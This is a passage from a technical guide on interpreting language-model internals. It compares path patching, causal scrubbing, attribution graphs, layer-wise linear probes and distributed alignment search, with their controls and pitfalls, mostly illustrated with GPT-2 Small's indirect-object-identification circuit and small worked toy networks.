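Path patching becomes harder to interpret as the distance between two components grows. Even if a signal from head 7.3 stays at the last token, it can reach the query of head 10.0 by many routes. It can pass through or skip each of the MLPs in layers 7, 8 and 9, and in each of layers 8 and 9 it can pass through any one of 12 heads or none. This gives 2·13·2·13·2 = 1,352 routes. Only eight of them avoid all other heads, and Wang and colleagues treat these eight as a single "direct" path when patching. Through all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the same count gives 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, routes.

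Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. The network computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. Giving each path its own copy of the input turns this into

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are the same, the output is unchanged. The researcher changes only x₃ to test whether the path through both layers matters.

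A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter. The researcher feeds a second input into all the other paths and measures the average change in the output. The researcher then divides this by the average change when every path under study receives the second input, and subtracts the result from 1 to get the *proportion explained*. A score of 100% means the omitted paths made no difference.

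Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. The standard explanation involves only a few paths, which are real connections but leave out much of what the heads do. In a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, it explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect. Adding paths through other heads in the first layer raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One head also increased the probability of earlier words regardless of what had followed them, and including the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%.

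The list can be incomplete even with a score near 100%. If an answer depends on a majority vote among several identical components, paths through any majority of them are enough to preserve it, although the model uses the others too. Paths can also seem unimportant if their effects cancel on the tested inputs. Path patching therefore cannot show whether the layer 8 MLP contains active parts that cancel each other or a direction that the model does not use.

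### The result depends on what stays fixed

In Wang and colleagues' procedure, other heads keep their original outputs while the MLP layers respond to the change. An effect that passes from head 8.6 through the layer 8 MLP to head 9.9 therefore counts as direct. Holding the MLP layers fixed too is also valid, but it measures something different because it excludes that effect.

The position signal works by changing where the Name Movers attend, so patching v should have little effect if a researcher keeps their attention patterns fixed, even if the model uses v exactly as the circuit study describes. But an effect through attention may not be genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that when trained directions have a larger effect than the whole activation inside the network, the excess comes mostly through attention.

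The choice of source input also changes what a path seems to carry. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small continues phrases such as "The organization estimates that 40-", where the next token is usually another number. Corrupting the number with noise before it reached head 5.6 reduced the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, and doing the same for head 6.1 reduced it to 83.9%. Giving either head the input from a phrase with a different number left the probability at about 88%. They suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the token is a number, not which number it is. Likewise, a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to name order should compare two runs that differ only in that order.

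### Who counts as a reader?

The split between the read and unread parts of the residual-stream direction relied on three heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Including all 36 heads in layers 9 to 11 would have made the test useless, because their query matrices together read the whole residual stream, so every direction would pass.

The result therefore depends on the earlier circuit analysis having identified the right heads. If a researcher leaves out an important reader, a direction may seem to rely on an irrelevant part when the omitted head uses that part. Including heads unrelated to the task makes the test easier to pass. The agreement between the trained and gradient directions reduces this concern in IOI but does not remove it, because the gradient comes from the same three heads.

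Components that read from a direction may also respond to it in ways that a matrix or an average gradient does not capture. Makelov and colleagues could use one gradient for all sentences because a head's attention scores depend almost linearly on the residual stream. The step that turns these scores into attention weights is not linear, so the same change in score can change the weights a lot in one sentence and very little in another. An MLP layer applies a nonlinearity immediately after its input matrix, so its response to one direction can depend on the values along many others.

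Nonlinear steps also make it impossible to assign every effect to a single path. In the two-layer network, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(y) = y², with a base input of 0 and a source input of 1. Then f₁ contributes (2x₃ + x₂)² to the output. Changing x₃ alone raises this contribution by 4, and changing x₂ alone raises it by 1, but changing both raises it by 9. The remaining 4 comes from the two paths acting together, so it can't be assigned to either one.

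### From causal scrubbing to attribution graphs

Path patching is closely related to causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022. A causal-scrubbing hypothesis also states which inputs a component should treat as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, replacing an activation with one from an equivalent input should not change the behaviour. For example, if v carries only the order of the names, its value can be replaced with the value from any other sentence with the same order. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case that makes no claims about equivalence. It needs only two inputs at a time, while causal scrubbing generally needs more and so takes more computation.

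Both methods require the researcher to propose the important connections in advance. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, can reveal connections that nobody had thought to test. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a substitute network that reproduces their outputs from a small number of active features, each with its own directions for reading and writing. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values for a particular prompt, so the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, much like the product of the writing and reading terms for v. The graph shows the strongest of these influences.

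The substitute does not reproduce the MLP layers perfectly, and the graph includes the difference as unexplained error terms. The substitute may also compute the right output differently from the original layers. In their original form, the graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed. For IOI, this leaves out the step in which the Name Movers use the position signal. A graph could show that a Name Mover copies "Mary" to the last token, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Researchers therefore still need to test the proposed connections by intervening in the original model.

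## What do probes at every layer add?

Patching, ablation and path analysis require the researcher to first choose a location in the model. Training a probe takes so little compute that researchers can train one at every layer and token position, which can show where the order of the names becomes available. The curve of accuracy against depth, or *layer profile*, often points to different layers than the ones where interventions change the output.

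### Building a layer profile

The researcher trains a separate probe of the same kind, usually a linear classifier, on each layer's activations at one token position. The training and test sentences stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the layers. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) did this for parts of speech in BERT. Their results fit earlier findings that grammatical information is most prominent in BERT's earlier layers. They advise researchers to compare trends rather than single accuracies, and to check that a trend holds for probes of different complexity.

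A second test applies a probe from one layer to the other layers without retraining it. If h₈ and h₉ are the residual stream after layers 8 and 9 at one position, and m₉ is everything that layer 9 adds, then

v·h₉ = v·h₈ + v·m₉

If layer 9 adds the same amount along v on every input, a probe that uses v still separates the two name orders after layer 9, though its threshold may need to shift. The residual stream preserves a direction by default, so a probe's success when transferred to later layers does not show that any component uses that direction.

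Low similarity between the directions at different layers can also be misleading, because the earlier difference may still be present. Suppose the average activations for the two name orders differ by (1, 0) after layer 8, and layer 9 adds a further difference of (0, 3). The new difference, (1, 3), has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the old one, but the averages still differ by 1 along the original direction.

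Changes of this size are common. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured the difference between class averages for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 language models. Within the regions of layers where a concept's classes separate most clearly, the direction of this difference at the first layer had a mean cosine similarity of 0.285 with its direction at the last layer. Estimation noise alone would have lowered the similarity only to about 0.97. Henry describes this as rotation, but the cosine can't show whether the model removed the old difference or only added to it. Testing the earlier layer's probe at the later layer can distinguish these two cases.

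### What a storage claim predicts

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position signal at the last token. A probe for name order should do poorly at that token before layer 7 and improve after layers 7 and 8. It should improve earlier at the second "John", where other heads detect the repetition. High accuracy at the last token after layer 4 would mean that some other component had already moved the information there.

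*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes a way to find such components. The method starts at the layer where a probe's score rises most and uses an attribution graph to trace which features built up the probe's direction. It traces a second graph from the model's next token, then ablates the features that occur in only one of the graphs. If the model represents a concept and predicts the next token by separate routes, ablating the features found only in the first graph should lower the probe's score without changing the token.

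The layer with the highest accuracy is a less reliable guide, because it can depend on which sentences are used. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an experiment with safe and unsafe prompts that held out a different group each time. In one model, the best layer ranged from 27 to 45.

If the storage claim is true, the probe's direction should also agree with the one found by patching. But a probe's weights can differ from the direction used by the components that write the feature, even when both are correct. Suppose the activation is (f + n, n), where f is the feature and n is an unrelated quantity that varies a lot. The components write f along (1, 0), and the difference between the class averages also lies along (1, 0). The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), which are 45° away, because subtracting the second entry cancels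 n. The difference between averages is therefore the better comparison for identifying the components that write f, while a later component that has to cancel the same n may well read along (1, −1).

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They trained linear probes to predict how strongly Gemma-3-27B prefers a task, one for each of seven personas the model adopted. The weights of different probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, but one persona's probe predicted another persona's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. Low cosine similarity between two probes' weights is therefore weak evidence that the probes detect different things.

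### Controls on the probe

A linear probe on 768 numbers can fit any labels on up to 769 sentences if the activations are in general position. Accuracy on the training sentences is therefore meaningless for small samples, and accuracy on test sentences that differ only slightly from them is not much more informative. In IOI, the test should use new names and templates, including some templates in which the order of the names does not determine the distance between the two mentions of "John". Otherwise a probe for distance could score as well as a probe for order.

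A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this. A control task gives each word type a random label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. For parts of speech, "run" might always get label 7 and "table" label 2. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Ferreira and colleagues recommend tracking selectivity as the probe becomes more complex, because a fall suggests that the probe has become powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels.

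An untrained model with random weights is another baseline. Random layers still pass on much information about the input words and their positions, and a probe may be able to reconstruct the feature from it. If a probe does as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence that training produced a representation of the feature.

A probe may also get the answer from the input words alone. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, and attributes this to vocabulary differences between the two tasks the probes had to distinguish. For name order, a baseline that only counts words should perform at chance if the data include every pair of names in both orders, with each name repeated equally often.

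Gilg and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a probe on a separate model that turns text into vectors. In Gemma's default persona, their own probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones by 4.52 points. Under an evil persona, it scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15 points. The baseline probe scored the harmless tasks higher both times, by 3.23 and then 1.01 points, so the content of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. On topics absent from the training data, the correlation between their own probe's scores and the measured preferences fell only from 0.867 to 0.834.

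These controls help show that the activation contains the feature itself and not just a correlate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives word frequency as an example of a correlate, since it can help a probe guess a word's part of speech. None of the controls tests whether later layers use what the probe finds.

### Information that the model does not use

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show that a probe can recover information that doesn't affect a network's output. Their example network adds three digits i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output weights are (0, 1, 0). For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden activation is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. Probes on the first and third units recover i + j and k perfectly, but changing either unit has no effect on the output because only the second unit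 contributes to it. The first probe would do well on new digits and badly on random labels, so the usual controls would not reveal that the output doesn't depend on that unit.

If the probe sees all three units, its direction isn't uniquely determined. The weights (1, 0, 0) give i + j, and so do (0, 1, −1), since the second unit minus the third is also i + j. A probe trained to keep its weights small settles near (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which mixes units that the network uses with units that it ignores. Patching along this direction from the input (4, 5, 6), where i + j = 9, changes the hidden activation to (9, 9, 0) and the output from 6 to 9. That is halfway to the 12 we would expect if the network first computed i + j and then added k. A patch along a probe's direction can therefore have a partial effect because of how the probe spreads its weights.

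The direction that Makelov and colleagues studied in the layer 8 MLP has the same weakness. Most of the separation between its values for the two name orders comes from a component that the layer's output matrix maps to zero.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar gap in a trained model. They fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences are logically related, and looked for where it stores the relation between the sentences' object phrases. Probes recovered this relation at nearly every layer and position they tried, and measuring selectivity instead of accuracy made no qualitative difference. They then patched whole activations between every pair of 1,000 examples. The patches changed the output as predicted at only a few places, and the best match was in layer 4 at the adjective before the first sentence's object. Because they patched one place at a time, they could have missed places that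 hold one of several copies of the relation, but such copies would have to be very widespread to explain the whole difference between the probing and patching results.

A feature is likely to stay in the residual stream after the last layer that uses it. For example, later layers don't have to erase the order of the names once the last Name Mover head has read it, so a probe can still find it all the way to the output. High probe accuracy in late layers may only mean that the feature was useful earlier.

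### Information that a probe misses

Activations can also affect a model's answer when linear probes recover the feature from them poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, to count up to ten objects. In the middle layers, they copied an object's activation from an image with two objects to the same object in an image with one. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count only poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

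The special token from which the model reads its answer showed a similar delay. Probes could find the count in this token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it worked only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to the token in the middle layers, which would reduce the effect of a patch.

A linear probe can fail because the model stores the feature non-linearly. If one name order gives the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line classifies more than three of the four correctly, though a later MLP layer could separate them all. In the counting model, the probe may instead have failed because each object's activation held only part of the count. That would fit the results for images with four objects, where patching the activations of three of them never restored the full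 count. Huang and Chang also replaced whole activations, so the patch may have worked through some other signal.

### The language axis

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested whether a single direction at each layer controls the language a model writes in, using Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). At each layer, Srivastav calculated the main directions of variation in the activations for sentences in two languages and chose the one along which the languages differed most relative to their spread. Srivastav then steered the model by adding a multiple of the average gap between the languages along this direction.

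| Model and change of language | Layers where steering worked best |
|---|---|
| Qwen, English to Chinese | 17–23 |
| Qwen, English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Qwen, Spanish to English | 12–17 |
| Llama, English to Chinese | 4–6 and 11–16 |
| Llama, English to Spanish | 4–10 and 14–16 |

In Qwen, the effect was specific to the axis. With strong steering towards Chinese at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after an equally large push in a random direction. In Llama's late layers, random directions also changed the language somewhat.

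Ablation gave a different pattern across layers. Given Chinese prompts, Qwen normally wrote 89% Chinese characters, and removing the axis in early or middle layers didn't change this. Removing it at layer 24, the last layer, reduced the figure to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. In Llama, removing it at the last layer reduced the figure from 93.4% to 26%. Yet steering at the last layer worked poorly in both models, because the output tended to become repetitive.

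Srivastav suggests that the models store language partly redundantly, in more than one direction. Later layers could also write the language again after an earlier ablation, but not after an ablation at the last layer. Steering and ablation also differ in strength. One of the best steering settings in Qwen added three times the average gap at layer 17, which moves a typical English activation well past the Chinese average. A model may respond to such a value even if it doesn't normally depend on the axis at that layer.

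Srivastav did not report how accurately probes identified the language at each layer, so the study does not show how well probing agrees with steering or ablation. Results from other models suggest the agreement would be poor. Punglia and colleagues could identify the language almost perfectly at every layer of four models, even after removing the directions that best separated the languages. If Qwen 3.5-2B is similar, a probe would do as well at layer 12, where steering from English to Chinese failed, as at layer 18, where it worked.

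### Comparing probes with interventions

Gilg and colleagues measured how well probes predicted Gemma-3-27B's preferences at different layers, and how much steering with the probes' directions changed its choices. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly. To steer the model, they added a probe's direction to the activations at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at those describing the other. At layer 23, this could move the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and had nearly disappeared above layer 35, where the probes still predicted preferences well.

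Part of this mismatch may arise because Gilg and colleagues trained the probes at the end of the prompt but steered at the task descriptions. By layer 35, attention may already have carried the relevant information from the descriptions to later tokens, so steering there would come too late. A fair comparison of the two profiles would probe and steer at the same positions.

In Qwen-3.5-122B, their probe was even more accurate, with a correlation of 0.946 at its best layer, but steering there changed the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, and Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that steering along one direction has less effect in such models. The result therefore shows that accurate decoding does not guarantee control by this method, but it does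 not show that the model does not use the direction.

Results in multimodal models are similar. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on a single direction was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where changing the activation along that direction also had its largest effect. But judging by probe accuracy alone, layer 5 was no better a choice than any other layer from 0 to 15. In BAGEL, another multimodal model, probes could decode the feature only in certain layers, and changing the activation along the direction had no effect.

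*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe's direction with the directions that affect the output within one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe was trained to detect truth, and the model had to label statements true or false after being told to answer incorrectly. A sparse autoencoder divided the activations into 16,384 learned directions. Tiwari and colleagues ranked these by their alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change along each would shift the model's choice. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 directions, though about 2 would be expected by chance.

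They then ablated 16 directions at a time. Removing directions near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for directions that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random ones. The first figure should be the highest, because those directions were chosen partly for how sensitive the output is to them. When they ranked the directions on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

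Their alignment ranking also does not account for how active each direction is on real inputs. When they chose 16 directions by both alignment and activity, 17.6% of the answers changed. The probe was therefore more useful for finding directions that affect the answers than it appeared from its weights alone.

### What a layer profile can rule out

Comparing v·h with a threshold is a linear probe, so if v carries the order of the names at some place, the best linear probe there must do at least as well. If well-trained probes do no better than chance, the claim about v is false for that place and those inputs, even if the model stores the order there non-linearly. The researcher can also test v directly by measuring how well v·h alone separates the two orders. A good probe on the full activation does not show that v carries the order, because the probe may rely on other directions.

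Probing can detect a direction that is purely dormant, but not one that is partly disconnected, which is the kind that makes patches unreliable. In the network with hidden activation (x, 0, x), the second unit is always 0, so a probe can't recover x from it. But a probe recovers x from the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 just as well as from the third unit.

A profile can also refute a claim about which components write the feature. If, before layer 7, name order is already fully decodable along v at the last token, the S-Inhibition heads cannot be its only source. A rise in accuracy after layers 7 and 8 is weaker evidence for their role, because any of the 24 heads and two MLP layers there could have caused it.

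## Could the search or the intervention have created the effect?

A powerful enough probe can fit arbitrary labels, and a flexible enough search for a patch has the same weakness. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching it changes the output as the researcher predicted, so the effect may come from the search rather than from anything the model stored there. Patching a direction chosen in advance can also mislead, because it may create an activation that no normal input would produce, and later layers may respond to that activation in ways they otherwise never do.

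### Searching in a random layer

Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can find an effective direction even in an MLP layer with random weights. Researchers testing other MLP directions can therefore repeat the search after randomising the layer's weights. If the new direction works just as well, the success of the original search is not evidence about what the layer learned.

Makelov and colleagues randomised only one layer. The S-Inhibition heads still wrote the position signal and the Name Movers still read it, so DAS only had to find a new connection between the signal and the Name Movers. A control that randomises the whole model also removes the signal and the heads that read it, so a search that still succeeds must be flexible enough to work without any learned structure.

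### Searching with few names

A direction in the residual stream consists of 768 numbers, which DAS can fit to accidental details of a small training set. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained directions on sentences with only two names and one template. For comparison, they trained others on their full dataset, which has 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, divided equally between training and testing. They did this at every layer, in both the MLP and the residual stream.

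They had expected DAS to find working directions at every layer with the small dataset, since it contains only a few distinct activations at each layer. DAS did overfit, and the patches had a clearly larger effect on the training sentences than on sentences with other names and templates. However, the effects were only weak in layers where DAS had not found a working direction with the full dataset, so overfitting exaggerated the effect but did not make every layer look important.

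### Searching beyond linear subspaces

DAS multiplies an activation by an orthogonal matrix, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those of the source run, and then multiplies by the inverse matrix. The replaced coordinates therefore always correspond to a linear subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when any invertible function φ can replace the matrix. The researcher computes φ(h_base) and φ(h_source), copies the chosen coordinates of φ(h_source) into φ(h_base), and applies φ⁻¹ to the result.

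They proved that, without any limit on φ, such patches can make a network behave as if it used any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
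- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored.

In outline, the proof works because an activation that identifies the input contains all the information needed to run the algorithm. The function φ can put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and a record of the input in the others. After the researcher replaces the first coordinate, φ⁻¹ can compute the algorithm's answer from the new value and the record, then return an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The calculation then takes place in φ and its inverse, and the network only turns the resulting activation into an output.

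The last assumption is necessary because φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out when the researcher replaces nothing, and the network then gives its own answer. Interchange accuracy counts only patched runs, so a network may score well in an experiment without being able to do the task.

Sutter and colleagues found this for IOI. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. They tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. For φ, they trained a reversible neural network on a million patches. It reached 100% interchange accuracy in models of every size with random weights. The largest model begins to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of the model's training.

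These tests used new sentences but allowed the same names in training and testing. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a φ that worked for the random model, while the trained model still gave perfect results.

A flexible φ also removes differences between layers. In one experiment, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to detect when the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, patches for the two equality judgements worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the network had already combined the judgements by then. With a non-linear φ, the patches worked almost perfectly in all three layers.

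The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but training may not find it. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear φ exceeded 99% accuracy on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think that their φ was too small for the complicated function in the proof.

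### What a linear search assumes

Limiting the search to linear maps leaves much less room for the map to do the task itself. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear patches rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. However, these patches replaced half of the activation's dimensions and sometimes scored higher than the model did.

Limiting the search to linear maps assumes that the model stores the feature linearly. If a linear search fails, the model may still store the feature in another form. A successful search supports a claim about this feature, but it provides little evidence about whether models generally store features linearly, since the search could not have found anything else. Sutter and colleagues find the match between linear patches and the model's performance suggestive, but they admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear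 maps.

Sutter and colleagues also tested patches on a network whose intermediate steps they knew. They trained it to compute (a and b) or (b and c), and to store the steps of that formula in particular neurons. A second formula, b and (a or c), always gives the same result but has different intermediate steps. Linear patches were almost perfectly accurate for the first formula and about 75% accurate for the second. Non-linear patches were almost equally accurate for both, so their accuracy could not show which formula the network used.

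This result supports using linear searches where the assumption is true. It was true here because the training had put each step in its own neurons. The result does not show how often the assumption is true in ordinary language models. A linear search can also find a direction that the model does not use, as happened with the random MLP layer.

### Activations that normal inputs do not produce

A subspace patch combines values from two runs, so it may create an activation that the model never produces itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* with activations that fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove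 that, with enough pairs, this happens for nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace's size and orientation. They used the *earth mover's distance*, which is how far, on average, the points of one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

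An intervention that produces unnatural activations is harmless to a claim if the unnatural part affects nothing the claim depends on. For example, a change in the null space of the next matrix doesn't change that matrix's output. But it can change how much individual neurons contribute to that output, so it may still undermine a claim about those contributions.

Whether it matters that a patch creates an unnatural activation depends on the claim being tested. In a network with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), patching the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 7 into an input of 3 gives (5, 2, 3). This differs from the natural activation for an input of 7, (7, 0, 7), by (−2, 2, −4), which has no effect on the output because 2·2 − 4 = 0. The difference is therefore harmless to a claim about the output alone, but it undermines the claim that the network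 normally uses the patched direction, because the patch's effect comes from the second unit, which is normally inactive.

### The same change in two contexts

Grant and colleagues built another small network to show how a harmful departure can go unnoticed. It has an activation with four entries and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

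Inputs of class A have the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit is 1 for all four.

A researcher who wants to turn a class B activation into a class A one might add the difference between the two classes' averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first class B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). There, u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5, so the change works only through u₃, which is inactive on normal inputs. For the second class B activation, the same vector works through u₁, which class A inputs also activate.

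The network then computes a score of u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ for A, 0.25 for B, and u₃ + c − 1 for a third answer, C, where c depends on the context. It outputs the answer with the highest score, and a tie goes to the earlier letter.

| Activation | Scores for A, B and C when c = 0.5 | Scores for A, B and C when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 (A) | 0.25, 0.25, 0 (A) |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0.25, −0.5 (B) | 0, 0.25, 0 (B) |
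| The same class B activation after the change | 0.25, 0.25, 0 (A) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 (C) |

In the first context, the change produces the predicted answer, and its extra effect on C's score makes no difference. In the second context, the same effect makes the network answer C, which it would do on a normal input only if c were above 1.25. Experiments in the first context alone would seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

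The scores for A and B differ by the same amount in both contexts, so a researcher who measured only this difference would also miss the problem. Similarly, in IOI, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" does not show whether a patch has made a third word more likely than either name.

### Keeping patches close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce such departures by changing how DAS trains its subspace. For each patch, they averaged natural activations that already had the feature values the patch was supposed to produce. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

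½|h_patched − h_target|² − ½cos(h_patched, h_target)

where h_target is that average and cos is the cosine similarity. The penalty, called the *counterfactual latent loss*, is smallest when the patched activation equals the target. Grant and colleagues applied it to an earlier Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With a small weight on the penalty, the patched activations were closer to the natural ones and the interchange accuracy did not fall.

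They also tested a version that penalises departures only within the subspaces that carry the features. The data were artificial, with ten classes arranged along two known directions and 16 further dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance along the two directions was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 after training on this penalty alone, and interchange accuracy was above 99% with both. The subspaces found with the penalty also worked better on classes held out of training. Across these tests, the distance during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the held-out classes.

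The better transfer is evidence that the penalty does more than make the activations look normal, but only in a simple artificial task. Grant and colleagues also warn that a shorter distance does not guarantee that the patch avoids abnormal pathways. One reason is that the average of natural activations from one class can be an activation that the model never produces and does not assign to that class. In their three-unit network, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three hidden units are 0 for this average, so the network would answer B with either value of c.

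Bao and colleagues proposed a different change to the training objective in 2026. Their method, Concept DAS (CDAS), trains a patch so that the model's output distribution matches its own distribution in the counterfactual case. Ordinary DAS instead makes the desired answer as probable as possible, which can reward effects larger than those of patching the whole activation. Matching distributions removes that incentive. It also covers every possible next word, so it should discourage patches that raise the probability of an unrelated answer.

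However, CDAS compares outputs, not internal activations. In the network with hidden activation (x, 0, x), patching the misleading direction gives exactly the same output as the source run, so that direction would satisfy an objective of this kind.

### Controls for a name-order direction

The first control for the name-order direction in IOI is to test it on new names and templates, since Sutter and colleagues' results show that testing on new sentences with familiar names is not enough. But the direction in the layer 8 MLP kept its effect on new names and a new template, so this control can only rule out overfitting.

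A researcher should also repeat the whole search on a model with random weights, using the same number of dimensions and training examples. If the search succeeds there too, it is too flexible for its results on the trained model to count as evidence. For a direction in an MLP layer, the researcher should repeat the search with only that layer randomised. The residual stream has no weights of its own, so for a direction there, the researcher could randomise the S-Inhibition heads instead. If those heads produce the signal, a new search after layer 8 should find a much weaker effect.

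Sutter and colleagues note that in 2024 Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks used for probes to interventions. The researcher trains the search to produce arbitrary answers, then checks how much better it does when trained to produce the real ones.

A patched activation's distance from natural activations is useful mainly as a warning. The researcher should compare it with the distance between two samples of natural activations, and check whether the difference affects later components. The raw distance can even be smaller for the wrong direction. In the network with hidden activation (x, 0, x), the misleading patch gives (5, 2, 3), which is about 2.4 from the nearest natural activation. Patching the third unit, which carries the input to the output, gives (3, 0, 7), which is about 2.8 away.

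Finally, the researcher should repeat the patch in contexts that did not influence the search, such as longer sentences, sentences with a third name, or ordinary text in which the order of two names matters. The researcher should record the model's most likely word as well as the logit difference. No one can test every context, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge, so a harmful departure may exist even if these tests don't find one.

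### What a benchmark score shows

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods on the same models and tasks. One part scores how well each method locates a variable, such as the position signal in IOI, by checking whether patching the chosen location has the predicted effect. DAS performed best on this part, and the directions learned by sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

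These scores help researchers choose a method because they show which one finds the most effective patches under the same conditions. DAS has an advantage because it trains for nearly the same result that the benchmark measures. A high score also does not show that the model normally uses the place the method found. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on IOI in models with random weights, which had no learned position signal to find.

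## Could the feature occupy several directions, or a curve?

The claim that direction v in the residual stream after layer 8 carries the order of the names assumes that one direction is enough and that one place in the model holds it. A patch along v can succeed even if either assumption is wrong. The model may keep copies of the feature elsewhere, the feature may need several dimensions, or several places may each hold part of it. In the simplest cases, these possibilities give different results:

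| Where the feature is | Effect of patching v alone | What a probe finds outside v | Test that tells it from a single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along v only | Full, for every pair of values | Nothing | |
| In copies | Often partial or absent | The whole feature | Patch the copies separately, then together |
| In several dimensions | Works for some pairs of values only | The part that v misses | Patch between many pairs of values, along v and in a larger subspace |
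| In parts, at several places | Partial | Other parts of the feature | Patch the places separately, then together |

### Copies

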